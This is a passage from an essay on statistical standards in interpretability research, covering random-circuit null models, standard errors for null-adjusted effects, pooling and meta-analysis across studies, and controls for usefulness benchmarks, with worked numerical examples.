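| Null score and its spread | Mean 0.70 and standard deviation 0.05, from 25 random circuits of the same size | Measuring the gain over the null and how unusual it is |
| Interval | 0.81 to 0.89, from 320 new prompts | Weighing the study against others |
| Settings | Model version, ablation, prompts, circuit size and search seed | Repeating the analysis |
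| Number of analyses tried | Twelve circuit sizes, with the choice made on separate prompts | Correcting for selection |
| Data for each input | Answers of the model, the circuit and each random circuit on every prompt | Applying a different score or null later |

The last item is perhaps the most useful, because it can make up for problems with many of the others. If the release includes the logits, another team can use a different measure or resample the prompts without running the network.

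These items need not take much compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that some null models take only one pass through the network and that a bootstrap can reuse stored activations. The paper recommends that authors explicitly state their nulls, uncertainty and the scope of the claim, but it does not require its own mathematical notation.

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) already comes close to this standard. It studies Mamba models, which process text without attention, and lists 12,096 planned combinations of model, intervention, location, task and seed. The researchers evaluated 6,048 of them. Knowing the total lets readers correct for multiple tests. The paper gives bootstrap intervals and subtracts the average effect of an equal number of random components. It reports differences rather than ratios because ratios become unstable when the random effect is close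 to zero.

### Pooling two studies

In a second hypothetical study, Study B, a team tests a circuit for the same task in a different model, using the same kind of swap. The circuit matches the model on 75% of 210 prompts, while 25 random circuits average 40%. A researcher can compare the two studies by adjusting each score for its null, as was done earlier for IIA.

Both the score and the null are estimates, so the standard error (SE) of the adjusted effect, a, has to include both. If the two errors are independent, it is approximately

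SE of a = √(SE of score² + (1 − a)² × SE of null²) / (1 − null).

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score (SE) | 0.85 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.03) |
| Null (SE) | 0.70 (0.01) | 0.40 (0.02) |
| Adjusted effect (SE) | 0.50 (0.069) | 0.58 (0.052) |
| Weight in the pooled estimate | 36% | 64% |

On the raw scores, Study A's circuit appears stronger by 0.10, or 2.8 standard errors. After the adjustment, Study B's circuit scores 0.08 higher, but this is only about one standard error. The 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from −0.09 to 0.25, so the data do not show which model's circuit accounts for more of the behaviour.

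To pool the effects, the researcher takes their average, weighting each by 1/SE². The pooled effect is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.041 and a 95% interval of 0.47 to 0.63. Study B gets more weight even though its raw score is less precise, because its lower null magnifies errors less.

If both teams tested the random circuits on the same prompts as the real one, the errors are not independent. Resampling the prompts would then give a better standard error, which is another reason to release the data for each input.

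### When pooling is meaningless

If Study B's adjusted effect had been 0.10 with the same standard error, the formula would give a pooled effect of 0.25 and an interval of 0.16 to 0.33, which excludes both studies' results. This method, called a fixed-effect analysis, assumes that all studies estimate the same true value, and here they clearly do not.

A random-effects analysis allows the true value to vary between studies and estimates that variation. Here, a standard version gives an average of 0.30 with an interval from −0.09 to 0.69. This interval reflects the uncertainty better but is hardly informative, and two studies are too few to estimate the variation well. It would be more useful to investigate why the results differ.

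Often the studies measured different things. An average of the IOI circuit's two faithfulness scores, 87% and almost 150%, would describe neither experiment. Adjusting for the null doesn't solve this, because a score of 0.50 relative to guessing measures something different from 0.50 relative to random circuits. Circuits for different tasks, such as name completion and arithmetic, raise the same problem. Researchers can average the effects, but the result depends on which tasks they happened to study.

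Pooling results can mislead even when the studies match in every setting. Two papers that test GPT-2 small on the same public prompts share much of their error, so treating them as independent makes the pooled interval too narrow. If teams publish only circuits that outperform the null, the pooled effect will be too high no matter how many studies it includes.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends standard effect sizes, preregistration and shared data so that the field can eventually do meta-analyses. For now, I expect the best opportunities for meta-analysis to be replications of one experiment that use the same intervention across several models.

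### Exploration and practical usefulness

Researchers often find mechanisms by trying many things quickly, and a rule that every plot needs a null distribution would slow them down. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses. Lan and colleagues likewise think the field benefited from starting without fixed standards. The exemption works if authors label the work as exploratory and test the resulting hypothesis on new data, but not if they present a pattern found after hundreds of attempts as a finding in the abstract.

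A more basic objection is that scores for mechanisms are the wrong target. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, testable stand-ins for those problems. If a method helps people detect or correct a model's bad behaviour, its users may not care whether the circuit it finds has a faithfulness of 0.75 or 0.85.

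This approach makes results easier to compare because its units have a practical meaning that can be understood without a theory of circuits. A method that catches 30 more harmful answers out of 1,000 is better than one that catches 10 more, provided that both are run on the same test cases and raise the same number of false alarms.

But usefulness tests need controls too. Suppose steering a model along a "deception" direction reduces false statements by 30 percentage points. If a random direction of the same length reduces them by 25 points, most of the reduction comes from disturbing the model rather than from anything specific to deception. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a benchmark of usefulness can produce false discoveries if it has no null or measure of uncertainty. Lan and colleagues add that someone still has to define what it means to "steer well" and check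 that the benchmark resembles real use.

Pragmatic researchers already accept part of this. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises trying simple methods such as prompting and probing first, and designing new ones only after those fail. *CircuitKIT* compares circuit-guided changes to models with matched conventional methods and reports where the circuit gives no advantage. A strong baseline shows whether a method is worth using, while a random control shows whether its success depends on the structure it is supposed to have found. An engineer choosing a tool may need only the baseline, but a researcher who says that the tool works because it has found a mechanism needs both.
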